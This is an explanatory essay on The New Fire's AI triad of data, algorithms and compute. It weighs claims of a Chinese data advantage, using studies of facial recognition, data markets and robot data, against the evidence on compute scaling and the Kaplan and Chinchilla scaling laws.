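# The New Fire on Data, Algorithms and Computing Power, and the Limits of China's Data Advantage

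## What does The New Fire argue, and what view does it oppose?

*The New Fire: War, Peace, and Democracy in the Age of AI* (2022), by Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie, is a book about how artificial intelligence works and how it may shift power between states. Buchanan and Imbrie trace recent progress in AI to data, algorithms and computing power, three inputs that Buchanan had named the AI triad two years earlier. Governments have a practical reason to care which input matters most, because in the late 2010s many people in business and defence circles expected China's data to give it the lead in AI. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google China, made the best-known case for this view in *AI Superpowers* (2018).

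### The book and its two questions

MIT Press published *The New Fire* in March 2022. Buchanan and Imbrie both came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University, where Buchanan directed a project on AI and cybersecurity and Imbrie was a senior fellow. By publication day, Buchanan worked in the White House's science and technology office and Imbrie at the State Department, but they had finished the book before either job began, according to its author note. The book is therefore a fair record of what they thought before they worked on policy in government. Buchanan had become the White House's special adviser on AI by the time John Ringquist (2024) reviewed the book for the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*.

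*The New Fire* opens with a part called "Ignition", whose first three chapters are "Data", "Algorithm" and "Compute" (the industry's word for computing power). They run roughly 20, 26 and 24 pages, so their lengths don't suggest that data is a minor matter. The next chapter covers how AI fails, the following four cover its uses in science, weapons, hacking and disinformation, and the last two are titled "Fear" and "Hope". James Voorhees, in *Book Review* for the security news site The Cipher Brief, describes how the early chapters teach the technology through games, first chess, then Go, then the video game StarCraft.

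Buchanan and Imbrie chose the title to oppose a common comparison of AI to electricity, which they consider too optimistic. Electricity is everywhere and is now safe, while fire can warm a house or burn it down, depending on who tends it. They gave another reason for the image in their mid-2022 summary of the book, *Forget robots taking jobs, these researchers compare AI to fire*. A wildfire "burns more each second than in the second before", and they see the same acceleration in AI because all three of its inputs keep growing.

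According to Voorhees, The New Fire discusses throughout whether autocracies can make better use of AI than democracies and whether China has an advantage over the West. Buchanan and Imbrie describe three camps in the debate. "Evangelists" expect great good from AI if people manage it well, "Cassandras" expect disaster, and "warriors" think that a country must use AI for its security before its rivals do. Parts of the book make China's position look strong. Google's staff and other technology workers resisted helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, a military AI programme, while the Chinese Communist Party can compel any company to work with the state.

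*The New Fire* still rejects the conclusion that AI will favour dictators. Its summary calls that conclusion "too fatalistic" and argues that democracies have an inventive economy, can agree on shared norms for the technology, and can bring it into their armed forces without giving up their values. The book describes what democracies could do and does not forecast that they will win. Voorhees calls its answers to both questions "even-handed", but would have gone further, because he thinks Xi Jinping faces hurdles that could easily keep China from becoming the innovator he wants it to be. He also found some of the recommendations on education and immigration either old or politically impractical. Andrew Robinson, in *Nature*, was warmer, calling the analysis "authoritative, coruscating".

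### How the three inputs work

Buchanan set out the triad in a CSET paper, *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy* (2020). It opens with a 13-word summary of modern AI: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computer scientists had long used this division, and Buchanan did not claim to have invented it, but he brought it to policymakers. In *AI Compute 101*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, Jordan Schneider credits him with making it popular.

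Machine learning replaced an older approach, expert systems, in which programmers wrote down human knowledge as rules. Buchanan's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that, with a great deal of help from grandmasters, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In machine learning, developers supply examples instead of rules, and the system adjusts itself until it handles the examples well.

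Suppose a programmer wants software that can tell whether a photograph shows a cat, a dog or a person. To a computer, a colour picture 100 pixels wide and 100 high is a list of 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel. The simplest classifier multiplies every number by one weight for "cat", another for "dog" and another for "person", adds up the products under each label, and picks the label with the highest total. These 90,000 weights are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. At the start the parameters are random and the guesses are worthless. Each training step gives the model a labelled picture, measures how far off its three totals are, and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training repeats this step for every picture in the collection, usually many times.

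The data here is the set of, say, 10,000 labeled photographs. The model learns about dogs only from these photographs, and it will also pick up whatever other patterns they contain. Buchanan and Imbrie describe a system that learned to detect skin cancer from dermatologists' photographs. The doctors had often placed a ruler beside the lesions that worried them, so the system learned to associate rulers with cancer.

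The algorithm is the scoring formula and the rule for nudging the parameters. A better algorithm learns more from the same photographs. Most modern systems use a neural network, which passes the numbers through layers of small calculating units to produce a score. Early layers can pick up edges and later ones ears or snouts, while the simple classifier only weighs pixels one at a time. Deep learning, the kind of AI that Buchanan's paper is about, is named for networks with many layers.

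Compute is the arithmetic done in training. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each example, so one pass through the photographs takes about 6 × 90,000 × 10,000, or 5.4 billion, operations. An ordinary laptop can do that in seconds.

Language models learn by the same procedure on a much larger scale. Their examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the task is to predict the next one, so the text itself supplies the right answer. Buchanan's example is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. According to his CSET paper, the engineers gathered almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes, and trained a model with 175 billion parameters on high-performance computers for days. For some of its writing, 88 percent of readers thought the author was human. Buchanan puts the work at "quadrillions of calculations", which is far too low as a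 total. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, that comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations, or some 300 million quadrillion. Data and computing power therefore depend on each other, because training a model of a given size on twice as much text takes twice as much computing.

How much data a developer must collect depends a lot on the type of algorithm. In supervised learning, someone has to label each example with the right answer. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabeled data, for instance by grouping customers with similar habits. Next-token prediction is closely related. In reinforcement learning, the system generates its own data by trial and error. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and adjust its parameters according to who won, without using any human games.

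The triad leaves out people, which is a real gap in a framework for comparing countries. In *AI in Context*, the US government's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) also listed data, hardware and algorithms, but put talent ahead of them because it creates and manages the rest. Imbrie conceded much the same in an interview with Bocconi University for the 2024 Italian edition, saying that "underlying all three components" are the people who design, develop and deploy the technology.

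### Lee's case for China

Lee was making his argument before *AI Superpowers* came out in September 2018. In December 2017, Axios' *New paper* (2017) reported on a paper he had co-written, which described China and the United States as being in a head-to-head race because of China's mass of raw data and its determination to own the technologies of the future. Like Buchanan and Imbrie, Lee emphasizes Go. In an extract published by the Asia Society, he describes the match in which Google's AlphaGo program beat a teenaged Chinese prodigy as China's "Sputnik moment", the shock that set off a national effort.

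Lee starts from the claim that the great discovery, deep learning, has already been made. It works and the research is public, so in his view the remaining work is to apply it to one industry after another, as engineers once did with electricity. In *AI Superpowers*, he describes implementation replacing discovery as the work that matters, and an "age of data" replacing one in which expertise decided who led. He grants that the United States is better at discovery because it has more of the elite researchers. But he thinks China is stronger at implementation, which calls for large numbers of competent engineers and for founders who will push a product into every part of daily life.

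Lee's argument depends mostly on his next claim, that once a country has enough computing power and enough good engineers, the amount of data decides how well a system performs. In his view, an average team with far more data will usually beat a brilliant team with less. If he is right, the American lead in top researchers loses much of its value once the main ideas are published.

Lee then argues that China has more data than the United States, and better data. China has more internet users, and they do more with their phones, such as ordering meals, unlocking shared bicycles and paying in shops. Lee cited an estimate that Chinese spending by mobile payment in 2016 was 50 times the American figure. Silicon Valley's companies mostly know what people search for and click on, while China's apps capture "oceans of new data about the real world", a line from the book that Richard Coyne's *China's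 oceans of everyday data* (2020) quotes. Lee adds that Chinese users are more willing to trade some privacy for convenience. The apps' records suit supervised learning well because a purchase or a repaid loan is already a labelled example, so nobody has to be hired to label it. More data improves the product, the better product attracts more users, and those users produce more data. Lee summed up the position as "China is the new Saudi Arabia", which CSET's *Messier than Oil* takes as its starting point.

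Lee treated abundant data as one of four building blocks of an AI power, along with hungry entrepreneurs, AI scientists, and a government that supports the technology. He devoted long stretches of the book to entrepreneurs hardened by copying and price wars in their home market, and to local officials eager to subsidise AI after Beijing made it a national priority. In his account, data links these factors because the entrepreneurs collect so much of it through their willingness to run delivery fleets and repair bicycles.

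In *Fortune*, Pressman and Chandler's *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (2018) reported Lee's prediction that China would overtake the United States as the global leader in AI within a decade, by 2028, and that smaller countries would have to align with one or the other. Lee also divided AI into four "waves". For each, he estimated the balance between the two countries in 2018 and predicted what it would be five years later.

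| Wave | Balance in 2018 | Lee's forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet AI, such as recommendations in apps | Even | 60–40 to China |
| Business AI, such as loan decisions from company records | 90–10 to the US | 70–30 to the US |
| Perception AI, such as face and speech recognition | 60–40 to China | 80–20 to China |
| Autonomous AI, such as self-driving cars | 90–10 to the US | Even |

These claims are more careful than the slogan about Saudi Arabia. Lee expected the United States to keep its lead in business AI because American companies had kept orderly records for decades. His reasoning there depends more on how useful the data is than on how much of it there is.

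Others held a cruder version of the view. Schneier on Security's *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race* (2019) describes the conventional story among foreign-policy and defence experts, in which China is an unrestrained surveillance state and Western countries hold back out of concern for privacy, so China will collect more data and build more powerful AI. The data in that story comes from the state's cameras and files, whereas in Lee's it comes mainly from companies whose apps customers find useful. Buchanan and Imbrie's question about autocracies applies most directly to the surveillance story, and their question about China applies to both.

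### Where the two sides disagree

Neither Voorhees nor Ringquist indicates in their reviews that *The New Fire* challenges Lee by name, and the authors' own summary mentions neither him nor China. The two books take opposing positions, but they disagree less than the contrast might suggest, because Buchanan had already accepted much of the case for China's strength in AI. In his 2020 essay *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, he wrote that China "does well in both" data and algorithms, with a bureaucracy that gathers enormous amounts of data and companies that had made notable strides in algorithms.

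Buchanan complained that people treated computing power as "a boring commodity, unworthy of serious attention". Lee did name compute among the things a successful algorithm needs, in a talk that the consultant Jeff Towson wrote up. But he treated it as a threshold that a serious country would meet, and he left it out of his four building blocks. Above that threshold, Lee thought further gains came mainly from more data, while Buchanan thought compute continued to set limits and that a country could run short of it.

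They also differ on whether the age of discovery had ended. Lee's argument depends on the basic technique staying roughly as it was in 2018, so that countries compete mainly on how well they apply it. If the inputs and methods keep accelerating, as the fire comparison implies, a lead in applications may not last, because a new kind of system can overtake products built on the old one. Part of the disagreement may arise because they were considering different kinds of AI. Lee's forecasts are mostly about products in daily use, such as payment apps and self-driving cars, while Buchanan's main example was GPT-3, then a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general systems in existence. A country could plausibly lead in only one of these areas.

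## Does having more data make a country better at AI?

Two years before *The New Fire* came out, Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) concluded in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* that neither the United States nor China had a "definitive or generalized advantage in data". They thought comparing the two countries' data made sense only for a particular industry, application or company. They suspected that the amount of data a country holds matters less than whether its institutions make the data available and combine it.

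The New Fire lists China's advantages as more than 800 million mobile internet users and apps such as WeChat, which record daily life in unusual detail and help most in e-commerce. It cites an estimate that China would hold 30 percent of the world's data by 2030, but calls the estimate crude. Chinese agencies and companies struggled to combine their datasets, and vague new privacy rules hindered both Chinese and foreign firms. The United States had more cloud storage, and its companies made wide use of analytics software and held plenty of business records. Its largest technology companies earned most of their revenue abroad, so their data came from a wider range of people. American military sensors collected more data, in more places, than any rival's, although much of it sat in separate systems or in an unusable form.

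These strengths offset each other, but Imbrie and his co-authors did not try to measure whether either side's were greater, so the opposite conclusion was still possible. In November 2021 Matt Pottinger and David Feith, two former Trump administration officials, called data "the oil of the 21st century" and wrote that China was winning the contest for it, in an essay carried by CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank.

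### Five ways to have more data

Matt Sheehan's *Much Ado About Data* (2019) made the comparison more precise by rating China and the United States on data quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access. It was published by MacroPolo, then the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. Sheehan compared data to labour, because a large workforce doesn't make a country rich if the workers lack skills or can't move to where employers need them.

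The South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* reports a tie between the two countries on quantity of data. WeChat had 1.1 billion users in 2019, nearly all of them Chinese, while Facebook had 2.3 billion around the world. A Chinese company could grow faster at home, but an American one could eventually reach more users. China has more internet users than the United States, as Lee said, but a company trains its models on data from its own users, wherever they live.

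Sheehan put China ahead on depth, meaning how many aspects of a person's behaviour the data covers. Like Lee, he pointed out that people in Chinese cities use phone apps for much of their daily life, which helps each app predict what its users will want next.

He judged that the United States had the advantage in data quality, because its records were more accurate and more of them were in a consistent digital format. If a Chinese agency trained a smog-warning system on false pollution readings, for example, the system would learn false patterns. A medical system can learn from a database of symptoms and diagnoses, but not from thousands of handwritten slips. American hospitals, companies and public offices had started digitising their records much earlier than their Chinese counterparts.

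The United States also had more diverse data. Google and Facebook had users of many more languages and nationalities than Chinese companies did, and a face-recognition system trained on a billion Chinese faces might struggle in Ethiopia or Norway. But Sheehan saw a strength in the range of incomes China's data covered. Chinese apps had detailed data on both rich Shanghai residents and poor farmers in Guizhou, which might help Chinese companies sell in other developing countries.

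China led on access to data from public places. City governments shared camera and traffic feeds with companies such as Alibaba, while some American cities had banned facial recognition. But Sheehan warned that many of the cameras had no AI attached, and that the authorities often couldn't store the footage or combine it with other records.

Each country therefore leads on two dimensions, and they tie on one. These ratings can't be added into an overall score because different applications depend on different dimensions. Shopping recommendations need depth, translation needs diversity, and medical diagnosis needs quality. Sheehan called his ratings a "relatively subjective" snapshot and invited others to measure the dimensions. He also expected the ratings to change as TikTok brought Chinese companies foreign users and American companies moved into payments and smart-home devices.

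### From raw data to training data

The quality problem is bigger than Sheehan's examples suggest, because almost no data is ready for training when it is collected. CSET's *Messier than Oil* explains that, for each application, people must first store the data digitally, clean it, convert it to a suitable form, label it, and optimise it for training an algorithm. Once this work is finished, a country reaches what CSET calls the experimentation phase. The first country to reach it has an advantage in that application, even if a rival has more raw data.

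Suppose a city wants software that spots car crashes in traffic video. Its cameras record thousands of hours a day in several manufacturers' formats, and nearly all of the footage is uneventful. Engineers must convert the files, throw out the unusable ones, find the few crashes and mark where each begins. A second city with a tenth of the cameras but a well-kept archive of marked crashes could easily build the software first.

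Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, had run into the same problem on Project Maven. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's AI Problem Is 'Dirty' Data* (2019), he rejected the comparison of data to oil and said he treated data as "mineral ore", most of which is waste. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, estimated that a typical analyst spends up to 80 percent of the working day finding, accessing and cleaning data.

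*Messier than Oil* is mainly about weapons and other military systems. The Chinese government can order companies to hand over their data, but CSET expects this power to help little on the battlefield. A model learns from the conditions in its training data, and military conditions are seldom the same as commercial ones. *The Geopolitics of Data*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the brief, gives the example of a self-driving tank crossing ground torn up by shells. Millions of hours of city driving would teach it about lanes, traffic lights and pedestrians, none of which it would meet. CSET's argument is weaker for military work that resembles civilian work, such as translation or managing supplies, and CSET grants that commercial data has some use.

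In *From Data to Victory*, Emily Goldman and Robert Grossman (2026) similarly argue that the useful lead for armed forces lies in collecting and processing data, building models from it and getting those models into military systems. Helen Toner of CSET went further, rejecting both the belief that data is a huge strategic asset and the belief that the United States is behind China in it. Her first rejection is hard to accept without exceptions, given the evidence from Chinese facial recognition.

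### Police cameras and facial recognition

The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested whether government data helps companies innovate. A firm that sells face recognition to a Chinese police force gets to work with street-camera footage it could not collect itself. It can then reuse the footage, or an algorithm trained on it, in products for shops. But the police contract also takes up its engineers' time, so its commercial work could suffer instead.

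Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them to nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Their main comparison covers about 900 firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency. To measure innovation, they counted the new software and major upgrades that each firm had to register with a ministry, and used a neural network to sort these products by intended customer. The network matched human labels only about 72 percent of the time, which adds noise to the counts.

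They couldn't see how much footage each firm received, so they estimated it from the number of high-resolution cameras per resident that the local government had bought by the date of the contract. They called a contract data-rich if the area was above the median and data-scarce otherwise. They then compared the change in output after a data-rich contract with the change after a data-scarce one. Both groups got the money, reputation and connections that come with any police contract, so the difference between them should come mostly from the data.

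Three years after a data-scarce contract, a firm had released about 5.8 more commercial products than just before it, beyond the industry's general trend. For a data-rich contract, the increase was about 7.7. The difference of 1.9 products (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 2.9) equals 20.2 percent of what the firms had produced before their contracts. For government software, the difference was 2.9 products, or 51.9 percent. The commercial difference was about one product after a year, dropped to half a product six months later, and then grew.

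Firms with data-rich contracts were older and better funded than the comparison firms and had already released more software, so the result could reflect better firms winning better contracts. But the two groups had followed similar paths before their contracts, and adjusting for age, funding and earlier output hardly changed the result. It also held when Beraja and colleagues left out Beijing and Shanghai, left out contracts from a firm's home province, or counted only major releases. To test whether a data-rich contract just improved a firm's reputation, they looked at subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract, and still found an effect. Governments did not assign contracts at random, so some hidden difference between the groups could remain, but the study rules out the most likely ones.

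This is good evidence that more data of the right kind led Chinese firms to produce more facial-recognition software. The extra footage accounts for about a quarter of the growth among firms with data-rich contracts. Firms with data-scarce contracts had the rest of that growth too, though their contracts also bring some footage. The economists counted products and did not measure accuracy, but they found a similar gain in video software, the type that needs the most data.

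They also compared Chinese firms only with one another, so their result can't by itself show that data put China ahead of other countries. In 2022, according to Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage*, China had more than half of the world's roughly one billion surveillance cameras, and Chinese companies dominated the accuracy rankings of the US standards agency, NIST. Their success in an American test suggests that Sheehan's worry about systems trained on Chinese faces was less serious than it sounded. The magazine wrote that authoritarian states may have an "inherent and decisive advantage" in this field. Beraja and his co-authors were more careful and left open whether surveillance states have a general advantage in AI.

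Facial recognition is unusually well suited to benefit from government data. Police cameras record what the software needs to learn from, no private company has comparable footage, and shops want much the same product as police forces. The economists expect satellite images and health records to work in a similar way, since governments hold most of both. Street camera footage probably wouldn't help a translation program, a system for approving loans, or a model like GPT-3, which learned from text. *AI-tocracy*, a follow-up by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that local unrest leads Chinese governments to buy more facial recognition. The state's data and money may therefore favour technologies that help it keep control, which would give China a lead in a few fields but not in AI as a whole.

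The finding also matters for privacy law. Samm Sacks, a specialist on China's digital economy, told the South China Morning Post that the "myth" of China's data advantage was helping opponents of privacy rules in the United States. Yang told Harvard Magazine that such rules have an economic cost that tends to be missing from Western debates. Sacks and Yang can both be right, because a rule that slows facial recognition may have little effect on other kinds of AI.

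### China's market in data

The Chinese government itself treats a large pool of raw data as needing more work before it is useful. In 2020 it declared data a "factor of production", alongside land, labour, capital and technology, and in 2023 it set up the National Data Administration (also called the National Data Bureau) to get more data into use. The fullest account of this programme is *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a paper by the staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress.

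The programme works mainly through a network of state-run exchanges where companies and agencies list datasets for sale. Since January 2024, Chinese companies have also been able to record data as an asset in their accounts, usually at what it cost to produce. The data administration promotes an "AI-ready" standard that grades datasets on whether developers can train on them with little further preparation and whether they measurably improve a model. These are close to the steps in CSET's brief.

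The administration's head reported more than 500 petabytes of "high-quality datasets" in September 2025. By August 2026 the total had risen to over 1,815 petabytes in more than 126,000 datasets, according to Xinhua's *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom* (2026). Seven pilot cities employ about 140,000 people to label data, according to Global Times' *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). But volume is a poor measure of usefulness. GPT-3's filtered training text came to less than a terabyte, less than a millionth of the August 2026 total.

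The exchanges have done less well. USCC reports that many of their datasets are duplicates or of low quality. The largest exchanges trade a few billion yuan a year, in a data market that USCC puts at over 200 billion, because most buyers and sellers still deal directly. The official share of deals that pass through exchanges rose from under 5 percent in 2021 to about 20 percent in 2024, but that share includes deals that companies made elsewhere and only registered on an exchange. Fu and Zheng (2025), in *Why Have "On-Exchange" Data Trading Institutions Performed Poorly?*, found that the exchanges had little genuine trade and that some padded their figures. Chinese governments also publish more open datasets than those of any other country, but 85 percent of the data on their platforms was incomplete as of 2023.

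Companies have good reasons to stay away. China's largest technology firms regard their data as a competitive advantage and remember the government's crackdown on them after 2020. The law gives companies rights to hold, process and sell data products but doesn't settle who owns the data. NSDPI's *China's AI/ML Data Environment* (2025), from a research institute at the University of Virginia, adds that separate data stores and local protectionism hinder collaboration. Pottinger and Feith's fear and the older story about surveillance both depended on the assumption that the Chinese state could bring the country's data together more or less at will. After several years of trying, the state still has to persuade companies and its own local governments to share their data.

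Efforts to turn data into a financial asset have also had problems. By May 2026, borrowers had sold 20 billion yuan of securities tied to data, but most relied on other income for repayment. In June regulators stopped approving new ones, partly because local governments were using them to get around debt limits. The state has since taken a more direct role. On 20 October 2026 it inaugurated China National Data Group, whose founders include three telecoms companies and two power-grid operators, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026). The company is meant to develop data resources and support AI, but it is too new to judge.

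USCC nevertheless thinks the programme targets the right data. Developers everywhere have used up most of the open web, so the data that could still give one country an advantage is in companies, machines and public institutions. The web was never China's strength. The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) puts Chinese at 1.3 percent of web content and English at 49 percent, and notes that WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, don't share their data with outsiders.

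A Chinese draft plan from June 2026 calls for tested datasets by 2028 in manufacturing, energy, health care, finance and other industries (Jiang, 2026, *The world faces an AI data crunch*). These are largely the orderly institutional records where Lee and Sheehan both put the United States ahead. If the plan works, it will fix a weakness that data from China's hundreds of millions of phone users did not help with.

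### Data for robots

China's best claim to a data lead today is in robotics. Language models could learn from text that people had already put online, but nobody had systematically recorded how hands grip a bottle or smooth a bedsheet. Chinese companies and local governments are now producing these records in centres where people in motion-capture suits fold laundry and robots repeat simple tasks. China had opened more than 70 of these centres by the end of June 2026, with over 40 more planned or under construction, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026). Chinese manufacturers shipped 14,400 humanoid robots in 2025, about 80% of the world total.

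USCC argues that China's manufacturing base and the robots already working in it give the country a structural advantage, because each machine produces data that can improve others. This is Lee's loop of data and better products, with robots instead of phone apps. Robot makers also avoid some of the problems of the data exchanges, because they can collect the data they need from their own machines in the format they want.

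The quantity of robot data is again easier to show than its quality. In Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026), robot makers complained that the data they could buy was inconsistent. One supplier had gathered over a million hours of data, all without using robots. Zhang Yufeng, who runs the robotics company Unbounded Dynamics, said that collection centres lack the complexity of real factories and shops. China probably leads in usable robot data, but its robot shipments mainly show that it is good at building robots, and neither USCC nor Xinhua compares its usable data with what American companies hold.

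The most useful data comes from robots doing real jobs, but customers won't take on a robot that can't already do the job reasonably well. Xi Yue, a co-founder of the Chinese firm Robotera, told Yicai Global that a robot needs to reach about 70 out of 100 before it starts work, and that the data it gathers on the job can then raise it to 90 or more. Robotera's delivery-sorting robots took several months to improve in this way, and Xi expects better data to cut that to a few weeks for later robots in similar workplaces.

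## Why does computing power weigh more than data in their account?

Buchanan made the explicit case for putting compute first in his essay *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, which *Foreign Affairs* published in August 2020 with the subtitle "Computing Power, Not Data, Is the Secret to Tech Dominance". He argued that compute had driven the recent advances in AI and that the United States and its allies controlled its supply. These two claims need separate evidence, because an input can matter a great deal to AI and still favour no country if every country can get it.

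### The growth of training compute

Buchanan's main figure, which came from OpenAI, was a 300,000-fold increase between 2012 and 2018 in the compute used to train the leading AI systems. If phone batteries had improved as fast, he wrote, one that lasted a day in 2012 would have lasted more than 800 years in 2018. OpenAI's analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, starts with AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two graphics chips in less than a week, and ends with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's DeepMind. In this period the compute used in record training runs doubled every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years from 1959 to 2012.

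Buchanan gave three causes for the growth in computing power. Chips became faster, roughly in line with Moore's law, under which their basic power doubles every 24 months. Developers learned to train one system on many chips at once, and chipmakers designed chips for machine learning. Moore's law explains little of the growth, since doubling every two years gives only an eightfold increase over six years. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to the use of more chips in parallel and developers' willingness to pay for them. Most large projects ran on one to eight graphics chips in 2012–14 and on 10 to 100 in the next two years.

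Buchanan discussed these costs but did not treat spending as a separate cause. This distinction matters for his argument about China, which also has money to spend. China could easily match a lead in compute that came only from bigger budgets, so the American lead has to depend on the chips being hard to make or buy.

Growth in training compute has since slowed, but it is still very fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, puts it at fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, compared with OpenAI's figure of about tenfold a year for the earlier period. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, which together would give roughly fivefold growth. CSET had called the 2012–2018 trend unsustainable because of cost, hardware supply and engineering difficulty. It was right about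 the pace, but even the slower rate has multiplied training compute by about 10,000 since 2020.

One source of this growth may soon run out. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs, and estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, frontier developers will reach that length around 2027. After that, they would have to add chips faster to maintain the same growth.

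### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known reason to expect more computing power to keep improving AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. As computing gets cheaper, simpler methods that can use more of it overtake these programs. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, for example, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

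Sutton also cites Deep Blue, but he credits its massive search through possible moves, whereas Buchanan emphasises the grandmasters' help. Deep Blue had both, so it supports each argument less clearly than Sutton and Buchanan suggest.

The bitter lesson only partly supports Buchanan's ranking, because Sutton compared computation with hand-built human knowledge, not with data. He even credits the recent improvement in speech recognition to computation "together with learning on huge training sets". Lee could accept all of this, since he too thought expertise no longer decided who led. To rank compute against data, researchers had to vary both and measure the results.

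### What the scaling laws measured

In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview published in January 2026, Buchanan said the strongest technical signal was probably the 2020 scaling-laws paper, followed by GPT-3. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute. For that paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token. At a loss of 2, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of e⁻², or about 13.5 percent.

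Their main formulas each cover a case in which only one thing limits the model:

- Size: L = (N₀ / N)^0.076
- Data: L = (D₀ / D)^0.095
- Compute: L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute. N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants that the team fitted to its results. Ten times as much compute, divided well between model size and data, multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89. A loss of 2 falls to 1.78, and the probability of the correct token rises from 13.5 to about 17 percent. The gain looks small for ten times the compute, but some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude without levelling off, so developers could estimate what a much larger training run would achieve before they paid for it.

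The exponent for data is the largest, but these exponents don't show which input matters most, because each formula assumes that the other inputs are plentiful. The team wrote that all three must grow "in tandem" for the best results. Their ranking came from a different calculation, of how a developer with more compute should divide it between a larger model and more text. They found that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. They therefore wrote, "Big models may be more important than big data."

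GPT-3 followed this advice. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four. The total compute for N parameters and D tokens is therefore C = 6ND, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3. Buchanan's essay describes the same amount as 3,640 quadrillion calculations per second for a day. That comes to 3.14 × 10²³, which is also the figure in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

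OpenAI's comparison was strong evidence that scaling up improved language models. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that performance on most tasks improved fairly smoothly with size. The largest took about 1,400 times as much compute to train as the smallest. But all eight trained on 300 billion tokens, so the comparison couldn't show how more text would have affected performance.

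### Ten times the compute of GPT-3

The answer came in March 2022, the month in which *The New Fire* was published. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted their losses to this formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The middle term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the last term is the extra error from its limited training text. With compute fixed at 6ND, a larger model has to train on less text, so the best choice balances the two terms. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this balance in three ways, and each time found that size and data should grow at nearly the same rate, roughly as the square root of compute.

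They traced part of the disagreement to how Kaplan's 2020 team had run its experiments. It used the same training schedule for all its models and took some results from partway through a run. Those results looked worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length, which biased the conclusion towards larger models.

A developer with ten times GPT-3's compute should use about 1.9 times as much text (10^0.27) under the 2020 law, and about 3.2 times as much (the square root of ten) under the 2022 law. The practical difference is bigger than the gap between these factors, because GPT-3 was already too large for the text it had. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the 2022 rule of thumb as 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 had fewer than two.

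| Compute and rule | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| Ten times the compute, 2020 law | about 940 billion | about 560 billion |
| GPT-3's compute, 20 tokens per parameter | about 51 billion | about 1 trillion |
| Ten times the compute, 20 tokens per parameter | about 160 billion | about 3.2 trillion |

Under the newer rule, the developer should keep the model slightly smaller than GPT-3 and use the extra compute to train it on nearly eleven times as much text.

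DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 percent for Gopher. That was only one comparison at large scale, but *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other teams also found that size and data should grow at about the same rate. One of those teams found that a model needs fewer tokens per parameter if the text is better. Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

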